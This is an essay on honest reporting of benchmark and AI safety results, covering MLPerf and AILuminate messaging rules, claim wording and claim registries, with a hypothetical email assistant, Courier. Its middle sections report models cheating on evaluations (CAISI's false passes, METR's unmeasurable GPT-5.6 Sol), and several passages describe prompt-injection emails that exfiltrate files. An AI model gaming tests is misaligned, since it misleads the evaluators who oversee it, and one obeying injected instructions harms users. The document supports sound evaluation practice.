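Computer benchmarks have long had rules that stop testers from choosing the best of several results. SPEC, which publishes processor benchmarks, has testers run each program in its 2026 processor suites two or three times. Its software uses the slower time from two runs or the median time from three. Testers must also publish a "base" score, for which all the programs in a suite share one set of optimisations. They may add a more flattering "peak" score, with optimisations chosen for each program, but they can't publish it without the base score.

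The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats scoring as part of the protocol that evaluators design before the main run, and recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in a comparison. It allows evaluators to refine their scoring instructions after seeing early outputs if they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Teams should use a small pilot run to find scoring problems, such as a judge that sometimes returns nothing. If a team changes the rule after the main run, it should document the change and keep the resulting score out of the headline.

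If the method didn't settle the question, the team can still publish the three counts and the range: "Courier resisted 418 of 500 attacks and failed against 22. The other 60 produced no valid score, so the true figure is between 83.6% and 95.6%." The title could read "at least 418 of 500", which is true under every treatment. It shouldn't use 95.0%, or the midpoint of 89.6%, which has no meaning. To get a headline score, the team has to write the missing rule and repeat the whole test. Repeating only the 60 items would give Courier a second chance at the emails that made it freeze.

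### MLPerf: unofficial scores with a label

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, has separate rules for quoting results from MLPerf, which measures speed, and AILuminate, which measures the safety of chatbots. People may publish unofficial MLPerf results under certain conditions, but they may not publish unofficial AILuminate results. These were the rules in November 2025, and MLCommons does not appear to have replaced either set since.

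MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs the benchmark without submitting its result for review to put "unverified" next to every score and add the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review, so everyone else has to use the label.

Whether or not MLCommons has reviewed a result, the main text, table or figure must identify the organisation, the benchmark and its version, and the tested system. A footnote must give further details, such as the result's date, source and identification number, and a trademark notice. The footnote must be legible, and when an image has text beside it, the footnote must be in the text, not the image. Someone who copies only the image will lose the footnote, so it helps that "unverified" must appear next to the score.

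A company may compare an MLPerf result only with results from the same benchmark and scenario, in compatible versions, and it must point out differences such as the number of chips. If it compares an unverified result with a verified one, it must warn in a footnote that the unverified result may come from methods not allowed for verified ones.

MLCommons also restricts numbers that people calculate from the scores. Each benchmark has a primary metric, such as training time. Anyone who compares systems by cost or accuracy instead must say so in the text and in a footnote, and may not call the figure official. Companies that have submitted results may base energy-efficiency claims only on the power the whole system drew during the test, measured by MLPerf's method.

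In one example from the guidelines, two companies use the same chip in different configurations. The first system processes 1,000 frames a second with the chip set to 250 watts and draws 500 watts in total. The second processes 900 frames a second with the chip set to 150 watts and draws 400 watts in total. The guidelines permit dividing speed by total power, which gives 2 and 2.25 frames a second per watt and makes the second system 12.5% more efficient. They forbid dividing by the chip's rated power, which would give 4 and 6 and make the second system look 50% more efficient. The inputs to both calculations are accurate, but customers pay for the electricity the whole system uses.

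Companies that submit results must wait for the official publication date before announcing them, and everyone else must wait two weeks longer. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Lee, 2026) gives that round's release date as 16 September 2026. AMD, a chip maker that took part, published its account the next day, but a company that had not submitted results had to wait until 30 September. The extra two weeks keep unofficial results from competing with reviewed ones for public attention, but they delay unofficial criticism as much as unofficial boasting.

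Anyone can report a violation to MLCommons. If its executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group confirm the violation, they ask for a correction. If they can't resolve a dispute, the working group can vote on it. Violators must take the material down within three business days of hearing from MLCommons. MLCommons may also ask them to correct a claim they made at a conference, announce the violation publicly, refuse their future submissions, or permanently mark their results as non-compliant in its database. A ban on submissions is a serious penalty for a hardware maker that takes part in every round, but not for a company that never submits. If MLCommons objects to a launch post on a Monday, the post can stay up until Thursday, and most of its readers may have seen it by then.

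### AILuminate: official grades or nothing

AILuminate has four versions. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the demo has 1,200 prompts and an open-source judge. Two practice tests have 12,000 prompts each, and one of them uses MLCommons' private judge. The official test uses the private judge and 12,000 secret prompts. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results from any version but the official one, even if the results are labeled as unofficial.

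A system's owners may share demo and practice results internally if they always state which test they used and that the result is unofficial. MLCommons' own sample message breaks this rule because it gives a grade of "Very Good" on the offline practice test without the word "unofficial". An employee who knows the benchmark will understand that a practice test result is unofficial, but a marketing writer may not. People copy samples more often than they read rules, so someone needs to check a rulebook's samples against its rules.

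Anyone publicising an official result can link to MLCommons' site or state the overall grade. A stated grade must come with the system's name, the full benchmark name, the version and the language, plus a footnote with the retrieval date and a trademark notice. Companies may compare the grade only with official AILuminate grades from the same benchmark, version and language. They may combine several official results into a score of their own, but they must cite each result, explain the method, and not present the combined score as official.

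These details don't explain what the grade means. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines most grades by comparing a system with a "reference model", which combines the results of the two best-performing "accessible" systems. Accessible systems are models with downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The figures in the right-hand column below are illustrative and based on a hypothetical reference model that gives unacceptable answers to 240 of 12,000 prompts (2%).

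| Grade | Unacceptable answers | If the reference gives 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

In this example, a "Very Good" chatbot could give 119 unacceptable answers, and a "Good" one could do 50% worse than the reference. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard. The small open models in the original v1.0 results all date from 2024, so a v1.0 grade may compare a new system with much older ones. MLCommons explains on its website that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk, and that the test uses artificial single prompts and has substantial uncertainty. A company can follow the messaging rules exactly without mentioning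 any of this. A claim card for the grade should therefore require another caveat, such as "compared with small open models, in single-prompt tests".

MLCommons is more cautious with methods still in development. Its benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is a draft (v0.5). MLCommons runs it mainly on models with downloadable weights and leaves their names out of the report. Researchers can study and criticise the method, but no company can advertise its draft score.

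### Whether the ban is worth its cost

The argument for AILuminate's ban is strongest for practice scores. MLCommons encourages developers to keep using the practice tests until their models are ready for the official one. The practice prompts are public, so a developer could tune its model to them without making it much safer in general. If companies could publish practice scores labeled "unofficial", they would publish the best of many attempts, and a headline might well omit the label.

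But the ban also applies to people with no product to sell. Suppose a university researcher runs the demo on a popular chatbot and finds that 8% of its answers are unacceptable. The guidelines forbid the researcher to publish that result, even with a full description of the method. MLCommons runs official tests on other companies' public systems and had benchmarked 109 models by May 2026, according to its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. But it decides which systems to test and when. People from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among many other organisations, also take part in the working group behind the benchmark. Their involvement doesn't show that the grades are biased, but it is a reason to let outsiders publish their own findings.

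Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly all leading developers report scores on tests of ability, but their reporting on tests of responsible AI remains sparse. A ban on unofficial results makes published safety results even scarcer unless official tests replace the ones lost.

The ban also has a weak legal basis, because it rests on MLCommons' trademark in the AILuminate name. The demo prompts have an open licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and the testing software is open source. MLCommons' technical page states the ban on online practice results more narrowly than the guidelines do, barring people only from publishing them "with MLCommons name and trademark". Under that wording, the researcher could publish the 8% figure by calling the demo "a public set of 1,200 prompts". Readers would then have trouble finding the method, which is worse for everyone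 than a labelled result. A developer could likewise advertise its score on "an industry safety test". MLCommons might try to enforce the broader version, but United States trademark law generally allows people to use a name to refer truthfully to what it names. The AILuminate guidelines give an address for reporting violations, but unlike the MLPerf guidelines, they set no deadline for removal and list no penalties.

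As a compromise, SPEC allows companies to publish performance figures that don't meet its rules if they clearly mark them as estimates, because chip makers need such figures to plan products years ahead. It forbids estimates of energy use, because power consumption varies too much between individual chips for estimates to be accurate enough. The choice between a label and a ban depends on how far the unofficial number is likely to be from the official one.

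By that standard, AILuminate's ban on publishing unofficial scores is hard to justify for its online practice test, which MLCommons itself calls a very close approximation of the official one. The danger is that someone will tune a system to the test, and mainly the system's developer has the opportunity to do that. MLCommons could forbid developers to publish unofficial scores for their own systems and let everyone else publish with an "unverified" label and a full description of their method. Competitors would abuse this by publishing their rivals' worst results, so the ban might need to cover them too.

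An organisation that adopts the headline rule for its own publications avoids most of these problems, because its critics can still publish what they like.

### Scores spoiled by cheating

A team can follow the published method exactly and still get a misleading score if the model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. Cheating looks like an ordinary pass in the results table, so nobody will notice it unless they look for it.

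CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating and had people confirm each successful case. On the 498 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini gained five passes by cheating and o3 gained two. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 gained three and o3 gained one. Several models gained passes by cheating on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which has 15 tasks about exploiting known software flaws. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases, so these counts are minimums.

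Five false passes among 498 tasks raise a score by about one percentage point. On a 15-task test with one attempt per task, a single false pass raises it by almost seven points. Small tests therefore most need to be checked for false passes, especially because their tasks are often the hardest and most newsworthy.

If cheating is rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators can find the affected attempts and discard them. If it is common, they might build a check into the scoring that marks every such attempt as a failure. Discarding o4-mini's five passes instead of failing them changes the result by at most one percentage point. The difference grows as cheating becomes more common, and the two treatments also gave different results for Courier's 60 missing items. CAISI gives no figure for "rare", so a team that plans to use both treatments should choose a threshold before the run.

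CAISI also encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, or at least their settings and how they looked for cheating. The scoring field on a claim card should record whether anyone checked for cheating. Otherwise, readers can't tell an unchecked score from one that passed a careful check.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: reporting a failed measurement

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated too often in pre-release tests for METR to measure its 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same tools. METR noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect this rate.

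METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest and far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in that row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

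METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so the 11.3-hour figure was scored and could have been the headline under the unscored-result rule. But METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it put no number in the title. This suggests adding to the rule that the standard score should not lead by itself if another reasonable treatment of the same data would change the conclusion. The addition is especially important here because a longer time horizon would be more worrying, and counting cheating as failure gives the most reassuring of the three numbers, which may understate what the model can do.

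METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were probably not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable judgement, but it relies on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is evidence about models in general. A claim card should record the conclusion as expert judgement, so that nobody later presents it as the result of METR's test. The card should also note that METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, although METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

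The coverage was mostly faithful. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* led with the failed measurement, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) in effect did the same. Two articles are a small sample, but they suggest that journalists can build a story around an uncertain result when the tester is clear about the uncertainty.

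Such reports may become more common. NIST expects that cheating could become a larger threat to testing as models improve. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Despite METR's warning about the numbers, Transformer's article used the 11.3-hour estimate to rank Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR could have prevented this by leaving the estimates out, but then readers would not have seen how much the result depended on how METR treated cheating. Giving all three estimates together, with the warning in the same paragraph, was probably the better choice, since anyone who quotes just one has to ignore the other two.

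## Writing lists of allowed and forbidden wording

A writer can report the right number, such as "none of 300", and still put it under a misleading title, such as "Certified secure". The forbidden-wording field of a claim card covers only one claim, but words like "certified" and "secure" recur across drafts, so keeping two general lists as well saves work. The first contains phrases that writers may use if they have a specified kind of evidence, and the second contains phrases to avoid, each with a replacement.

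An organisation can build the lists from its old launch posts, sales slides and rejected drafts. For each phrase that caused trouble, whoever keeps the lists should note what went wrong, because the reason helps writers judge phrases that nobody has listed yet. Most risky wording falls into five groups, shown here with replacements based on the invented tests of Courier:

| Wording | What goes wrong | Evidence that would justify it | Replacement |
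|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutes: "stops", "secure", "tamper-proof" | A single failure makes the claim false | A design that rules the failure out | "None of 300 emails with hidden instructions got a private file out of the mailbox" |
| Status: "certified", "compliant" | Readers assume that an outside body checked the product | A current certificate from a named body, covering this version | "Our own security team tested Courier 4.1" |
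| Scope: "safe" | Readers fill in whatever danger worries them | Results for every danger that a reasonable reader would include | "Tested only against hidden instructions in single English emails" |
| Rankings: "safest" | The claim covers every rival, tested or not | Valid comparisons with all the products a customer might consider | "Resisted at least 418 of 500 attacks on Postbox-500" |
| Borrowed authority: "tested by", "trusted by" | Readers understand "approved by" | The named organisation's written agreement to this claim | "We ran Postbox-500 ourselves, and its makers have not reviewed the result" |

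### AGILAB's policy

AGILAB publishes lists of allowed and forbidden wording in its Evidence Claims Policy. AGILAB's software turns scripts and notebooks (documents that mix code with results) into applications that other people can rerun, and it saves a record of each run. The policy covers wording about those records in documentation, release notes, demos and badges. An AI developer could borrow the policy's structure but would need different entries, because it covers evidence of reproducibility in one software project, not the safety of frontier models.

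The allowed list gives six claims and the support each requires. Writers may say that AGILAB "records reproducibility evidence" only if the software has written a manifest, a file that lists what ran and what it produced. They may say that it can pass evidence to MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, only if someone has turned that connection on and the run has recorded the transfer. A claim may therefore be allowed for one demo but not another.

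The forbidden list has ten phrases, including these five:

| Forbidden | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "certified" | "supported by local tests, release proof, or published artifacts" |
| "court-admissible evidence" | "structured evidence bundle for independent review" |
| "EU AI Act compliant" | "designed toward auditability and reproducible engineering evidence" |
| "regulator-ready" | "reviewable by operators and auditors as engineering evidence" |
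| "full audit trail" | "bounded evidence trail for the documented AGILAB workflow" |

The replacement for "full audit trail" works well because it specifies which workflow the trail covers. The one for "EU AI Act compliant" is weaker because "designed toward auditability" describes an intention, which would be hard to disprove. The "or" in the replacement for "certified" lets a writer who has only local tests also mention two better kinds of evidence. Requiring the writer to name the evidence that exists would be safer.

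AGILAB also limits what its checking tool may do and what people may claim for it. The tool can recompute hashes (short codes that change if a file changes), check that references lead to real files, and compare a release's details with the local records. It must not rerun the user's code. A pass therefore means that the records are intact and consistent, but the result they describe could still be wrong. The policy forbids presenting a pass as legal compliance, certification, readiness for production or an outside auditor's approval.

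The tool's result codes include AGI_VERIFY_UNSUPPORTED_CLAIM, for a public claim that is broader than its evidence. Listing this code with those for missing files and failed hashes is a good way to get engineers to treat an overclaim as a defect. But an overclaim is harder for a program to detect than a missing file, because the breadth of "full audit trail" depends on what readers take it to mean. The policy doesn't explain how a tool would judge that, so a person probably has to decide when the code applies.

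The maintenance rule is the easiest part to copy. Anyone who adds a new claim about evidence must update the policy page in the same change as the code or artifact that supports the claim. Software teams review a change as a unit, so a reviewer sees the claim and its support together and can reject both. The rule covers only new claims, so an organisation that adopts it should also require anyone who removes a test to remove the sentences that depend on it. AGILAB lets writers mention planned features if they label them as plans and keep them out of badges.

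### When an absolute word is justified

A product's design can sometimes justify the word "stops" in a claim, but failed attacks can't, however many there are. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore advises buyers to beware of products said to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how they reduce it.

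Courier's makers could make a stronger claim if they changed the product. David C discusses limiting a model, while it handles someone's text, to what that person would be allowed to do. If ordinary software switched off forwarding whenever Courier read a stranger's email, the company could write "Courier cannot forward files while it is reading email from outside senders." Engineers could check that by inspecting the code. This change would still not justify "your files are secure", because Courier might save a hidden instruction in its notes and act on it later.

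Google's *Avoid excessive claims*, a rule for technical writers, warns that a page calling a product secure loses credibility as soon as someone breaks into the product. It recommends "helps with security" or "is designed for security", which remain true after a break-in. This wording suits documentation that stays online for years, where a test result would go out of date. But it gives customers very little information, because no break-in could contradict it. People writing a list for launch posts should prefer wording that a bad result could prove wrong, such as a count from a named test.

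Softer wording doesn't make up for missing evidence. Mahule rated 28.1% of the safety claims in the model cards and evaluation reports as unsubstantiated. Changing "safe" to "designed for safety" in one of those claims would make it vaguer but no better supported, so the writer should delete the claim instead.

### "Validated" and "compliant"

Status words such as "compliant" and "validated" need precise definitions because readers can't guess what they mean. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. According to NIST, "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means that the vendor believes its product meets the standard, while "validated" means that an accredited laboratory has tested the product, a government programme has checked the testing, and the product has a certificate number. The difference matters to US federal agencies because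 NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as no protection, as if the data were plain text. Most customers, though, probably think "compliant" sounds at least as official as "validated".

A company that builds a validated module into a larger product may not call the whole product validated. It may write "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* also requires the certificate number beside the logo. This is probably the most useful rule, since a customer can look up the number and see which version the laboratory tested. NIST can withdraw permission to use the phrases and the logo, and can refer unauthorised uses of the logo to its lawyers.

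These rules can still cause confusion. Companies may keep using the phrases for "historical" validations, which include certificates more than five years old, but not for revoked ones. NIST's list of common questions mentions "compliant" and "FIPS 140-3 Inside" in the same sentence, so a reader could conclude that vendors may use both based only on their own confidence in the product. Only the separate page on the logo makes clear that "Inside" requires a validated module. An organisation should define each status word and state the conditions for using it in the same entry.

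An AI company's list could allow the word "certified" only when the writer can state who issued the certificate, its number, the product version, the date and what the certificate covers.

### "Green" and "safe"

"Safe" is vague in the same way as "green", because each reader decides what it covers. Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has banned generic environmental claims to consumers, such as "eco-friendly" or "climate friendly", unless the seller can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" that is relevant to the claim. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) reports that the European Commission had cited studies that found more than half of companies' green claims in the EU vague or misleading and 40% completely unsubstantiated.

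A seller can avoid the ban by being specific. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific. The seller still needs evidence for the specific version, which must appear clearly and prominently on the same medium as the claim, such as the same package or advertisement.

Otherwise, the seller needs an official ecolabel or a top rating under another EU law, and this must support the whole claim. An EU Ecolabel does not justify "biodegradable" if the criteria for that kind of product don't include biodegradability. Environmental performance alone can't justify "sustainable", which also suggests things like fair working conditions. By the same reasoning, a good result on prompt injection could not justify calling an assistant "safe" if it might still give dangerous medical advice.

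The directive separately bans claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. An AI company would make the same mistake if it wrote "outside experts tested our assistant" when the experts had tested only the login page.

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is not legally binding, repeats older advice that a company should generally not make a claim if there is no space to specify it. That advice would suit headlines and social media posts. The document also says that sustainability reports for investors usually fall outside the rules, but that a company must follow the rules if it reuses the reports' contents in advertising. A company's own wording list should apply to system cards and presentations to business customers as strictly as to advertisements, whether or not a law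 would penalise a misleading sentence in them.

Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, argues that companies now can't make unfounded environmental claims but have no clear way to prove that their claims are true. The EU had planned a second law on green claims, but paused it over concerns about its effect on small businesses. The complaint is only partly fair, because recognised ecolabels let companies support some generic claims. It is stronger when no recognised scheme covers a company's product or claim. A company's list of forbidden wording creates the same problem if it bans "safe" without telling writers what evidence would be enough to use the word.

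### Rankings and borrowed names

EvalEval's guide for policymakers tells them not to write that a model "is the safest" or "ranks #1", because its database of published test scores does not certify or rank models. They may give the share of a model's results that developers or testers have fully documented and the share that came from independent evaluators, with the date of the data. They may also say that the database contains no safety evaluations of a model, which can be an important finding, but they must not treat the gap as a low score or as evidence of safety.

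The Evaluation Cards guide for journalists is looser. Instead of "best" or "safest", it suggests writing that a model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark and that the database has no independent results for it. This wording is better, but it still ranks models, and the scores may come from tests with different settings. The guide tells journalists to check for different settings before they write that one model beats another, and they should do the same before using its suggested sentence.

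Both guides also describe an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer deliberately did not make. A database can show that a detail is missing, but not why. The developer may have been hiding it, or nobody may have thought to write it down. A list of forbidden wording should cover statements about other people's motives too.

Claims that borrow authority are harder to spot because they are often true. NIST's list of validated modules includes product descriptions that vendors wrote, and NIST warns that it has not checked them and that they imply no endorsement. A vendor could quote its own description and add, truthfully, that it appears on a US government website. AGILAB's README, the introduction to its software, sensibly allows claims of external validation only when the project can link to a named reviewer, artifact or similar proof, and states that the link implies no endorsement beyond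 that evidence. AILuminate's restriction on unofficial grades addresses a similar problem. If a draft names another organisation, the simplest check is to ask that organisation whether it agrees with what readers are likely to conclude.

### Whether banning words works

Governments have tested word bans on a large scale with cigarettes. Many countries have forbidden "light" and "mild" on packs because smokers wrongly believed these cigarettes were less harmful. Thailand banned such words in 2007. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* used surveys of adult smokers from 2006, 2008 and 2009 and found that the false belief became less common after the ban, especially among people with lower incomes and less education.

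The effect of a ban may not last. A systematic review, *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, covers two before-and-after studies of national bans on these words. In both, fewer smokers held false beliefs after the ban, but in one the beliefs later returned to their earlier level. Studies like these can't separate the effect of a ban from other changes at the time.

Companies also find other ways to convey the same message. *The policy implementation playbook* (Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 308 sources on how the tobacco industry responds to new rules. Of the 25 that dealt with bans on misleading descriptions, 16 documented ways around the ban, and 15 of those involved design, such as colours or symbols that suggest the forbidden word. In the United States, for example, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. The review included only sources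 that reported some industry response, so these counts don't measure how often companies evade bans, though they do suggest where to look for evasion.

Sometimes the product itself is misleading. *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother*, a study of smokers in South Korea, concludes that the country's 2015 ban is unlikely to be enough, because the smoke from "light" cigarettes feels weaker and smokers take this to mean it is less harmful. A green padlock beside every email that Courier has read could mislead people in a similar way, even with no text.

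A writer could easily get around a list of forbidden words for Courier by writing, "Enjoy complete peace of mind. We attacked Courier 300 times, and nothing got through." None of these words is on the list, and the second sentence is roughly true, but customers will think that Courier stops prompt injection. David C warns against security filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. A forbidden list has the same weakness against a writer who is determined to exaggerate. But most writers use "secure" out of habit, and a list corrects that with almost no effort.

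Pictures and layout need a different check from wording. The EU's definition of an environmental claim includes images, symbols and brand names, but the European Commission explains that the ban on generic claims doesn't cover an image without words. Authorities have to judge such an image case by case, based on what an average consumer would understand from the whole presentation, and they don't need a survey to do so. A company can run a rough version of this check in five minutes by showing the finished page to a colleague who hasn't seen the results and asking what the test found. If the colleague answers "Courier can't be tricked", the page needs to change, even if every word on it is allowed.

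### What an automatic check can catch

A program can search drafts for forbidden phrases, but it can't determine how a writer is using them. AGILAB's README includes a table of what each kind of evidence does and does not prove. The word "certification" appears in the table three times, always as something the evidence does not prove. Elsewhere, the README labels uses such as serving AI models in regulated industries "Not safe as-is". A search for "safe" and "certification" would flag all four phrases, and a writer who deleted them to pass the check would remove some of the document's most useful warnings.

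Narrower searches produce fewer false alarms but miss more forbidden claims. AGILAB forbids "production-grade governance" but describes its own core software as "production-grade". A search for the full phrase would not flag that description, but it would miss "governance that is ready for production".

The scientific software project mmml avoids some of these problems by checking for evidence as well as words. Its *Evidence for scientific and operational claims* requires programmers who call a number in the code "safe", "recommended", "validated" or "optimal" to put an evidence label next to it or mark it "UNVERIFIED HEURISTIC". A programmer without evidence can therefore be honest without deleting the statement. A program checks that each label in the project's documents leads to a real entry and that any test named there exists.

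The program can still approve a label that leads to the wrong test. The rules require the test behind a numerical claim to measure the stated quantity, but the program does not check this. According to the project, its search for risky phrases does not replace scientific review, and claims that the search misses still require evidence.

For launch posts, an automatic check should send flagged phrases to a person rather than block the draft automatically. Suppose it flags 40 phrases in a month and 36 are harmless. At half a minute each, a reviewer spends 20 minutes to find four real problems, which is worth the time. The greater risk is that the reviewer gets used to false alarms and starts approving everything. Letting reviewers record harmless uses, such as "not safe", helps because the program then stops flagging them.

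### One paragraph before and after

Courier's marketing department submits this draft, with a picture of a shield above it:

> Courier 4.1 is the safest way to handle email with AI. Our certified protection stops prompt injection, and we validated it on a benchmark trusted by leading security teams. Your confidential files stay secure.

An automatic check would catch "safest", "certified", "stops", "validated" and "secure". It might miss "trusted by leading security teams", which borrows the authority of people who have never seen Courier. After looking up the claim card, the writer uses the wording that it permits:

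> In our October 2026 test of Courier 4.1, none of 300 emails with hidden instructions got a private file out of the mailbox. The attackers did not adapt to Courier's reactions. Up to about 1% of emails like these could still succeed.

Every word is now acceptable, and the paragraph is still misleading. It leaves out Postbox-500, on which Courier did worse. A customer who read only about the 300 emails would have far too much confidence in the product, and no list of words can detect a missing result. A reviewer who knows about the other test adds two sentences and removes the shield:

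> On the public benchmark Postbox-500, Courier resisted 418 of 500 attacks and failed against 22. The other 60 produced no valid score, so the true resistance rate is between 83.6% and 95.6%.

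## Keeping a claim registry and correcting what was published

Someone in sales will copy the rewritten paragraph about Courier from the launch page into a slide, the help centre will shorten it, and a reseller will translate it. When a new version of Courier comes out or an attack succeeds, the company has to find all these copies, but the claim card doesn't record where they are.

A claim registry collects the cards in one list and records each place where a claim appears. Every writer takes the approved wording from the same entry, so the slide and the help page stay consistent. The registry also keeps the sentences that reviewers refused, with their reasons, so that a new marketing manager doesn't reintroduce "Courier blocks prompt injection".

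The list of places where a claim appears needs the most upkeep. Anthropic, for example, restates findings from its system cards in plain language on a separate website, the Transparency Hub, so correcting a card may mean correcting the website too. Anthropic puts the card's section number after each finding, which makes the copies easy to match. Most companies' copies won't have such labels, and a text search won't find paraphrases or translations, so writers should log each new use when they publish it.

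### The life of an entry

Mobile-ID and FirstTry publish real registers, but no standard specifies the states an entry should pass through. These seven are a recommended design:

| State | Meaning | Courier's claim about 300 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone has proposed the sentence, but nobody may publish it | A writer submits it with its card |
| Approved | Reviewers have accepted the exact wording | Any writer may use it with its caveats |
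| Published | The sentence is public, and the entry lists where | Launch page, help centre, two sales decks |
| Challenged | Someone has given a specific reason to doubt it, and new uses stop until the owner answers | A researcher reports successful attacks |
| Narrowed | A more limited sentence has replaced it | The new sentence includes the researcher's result |
| Withdrawn | The company no longer stands behind it | The team finds that its logs were wrong |
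| Expired | The end date or event has passed, and nobody has renewed it | Courier 4.2 replaces 4.1 |

An expired claim was right about an old version, so it can stay in a dated archive. A withdrawn claim needs a correction notice.

Suppose that in November an outside researcher repeats Courier's test with 5,000 messages in the mailbox instead of 40, and 6 of 300 emails get a file out. The claim's owner has to decide whether this contradicts the original result or could be luck. If the true success rate were the same in both tests, each success would be equally likely to occur in either one, so the chance that all six occurred in the researcher's test would be about (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and mailbox size, which the card lists as a known gap, is a plausible one. A single success could easily have been luck, and it would have been consistent with the published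 caveat that up to about 1% of such emails could succeed.

The original sentence is still true, because none of the 300 emails tested in October worked and no later test can change that. A claim about a dated test can become misleading, but it almost never becomes false. The owner should therefore ask whether a customer would still draw the right conclusion from it. A customer with a full mailbox would not, so the company should narrow the claim.

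METR challenged a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five of the 16 had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR proposed saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15, after follow-up, gave the model a less than 50% chance of meeting the threshold.

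The proposed wording corrects the count and shows that "below 50%" was the most reassuring answer available. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as a "no". METR (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It published one review of the original report and another that assumed Anthropic would fix the sentence, so readers can still see what the challenge was about.

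### What should reopen an entry

The most common reason to review a published claim is a new version of the system, which may have the same product name as the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while an older one stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI tells them apart by month, so a claim about "GPT-5.6 Sol" that gives no month could refer to either.

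Older models' scores can change too. In the original GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said that its comparison scores for earlier models came from the latest versions of those models and might differ slightly from the scores at launch. A registry should keep both scores with their dates, or a writer who finds both may assume that one is a mistake.

A change to a test should also reopen every claim that depends on it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating another 53. A difference between time horizons measured on the old and new sets may come from the change in tasks.

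The analysis can change even when the tasks do not. METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task of length *t* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR (2026) reported that the fix cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with no changes to the models and no tasks rerun.

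METR then checked how much its other choices affected the estimates. Excluding public tasks, for example, reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR did not consider this another mistake, and suspected that it mostly showed how much a few tasks can change the result. Still, one confirmed error is a good reason to look for others in the same calculation.

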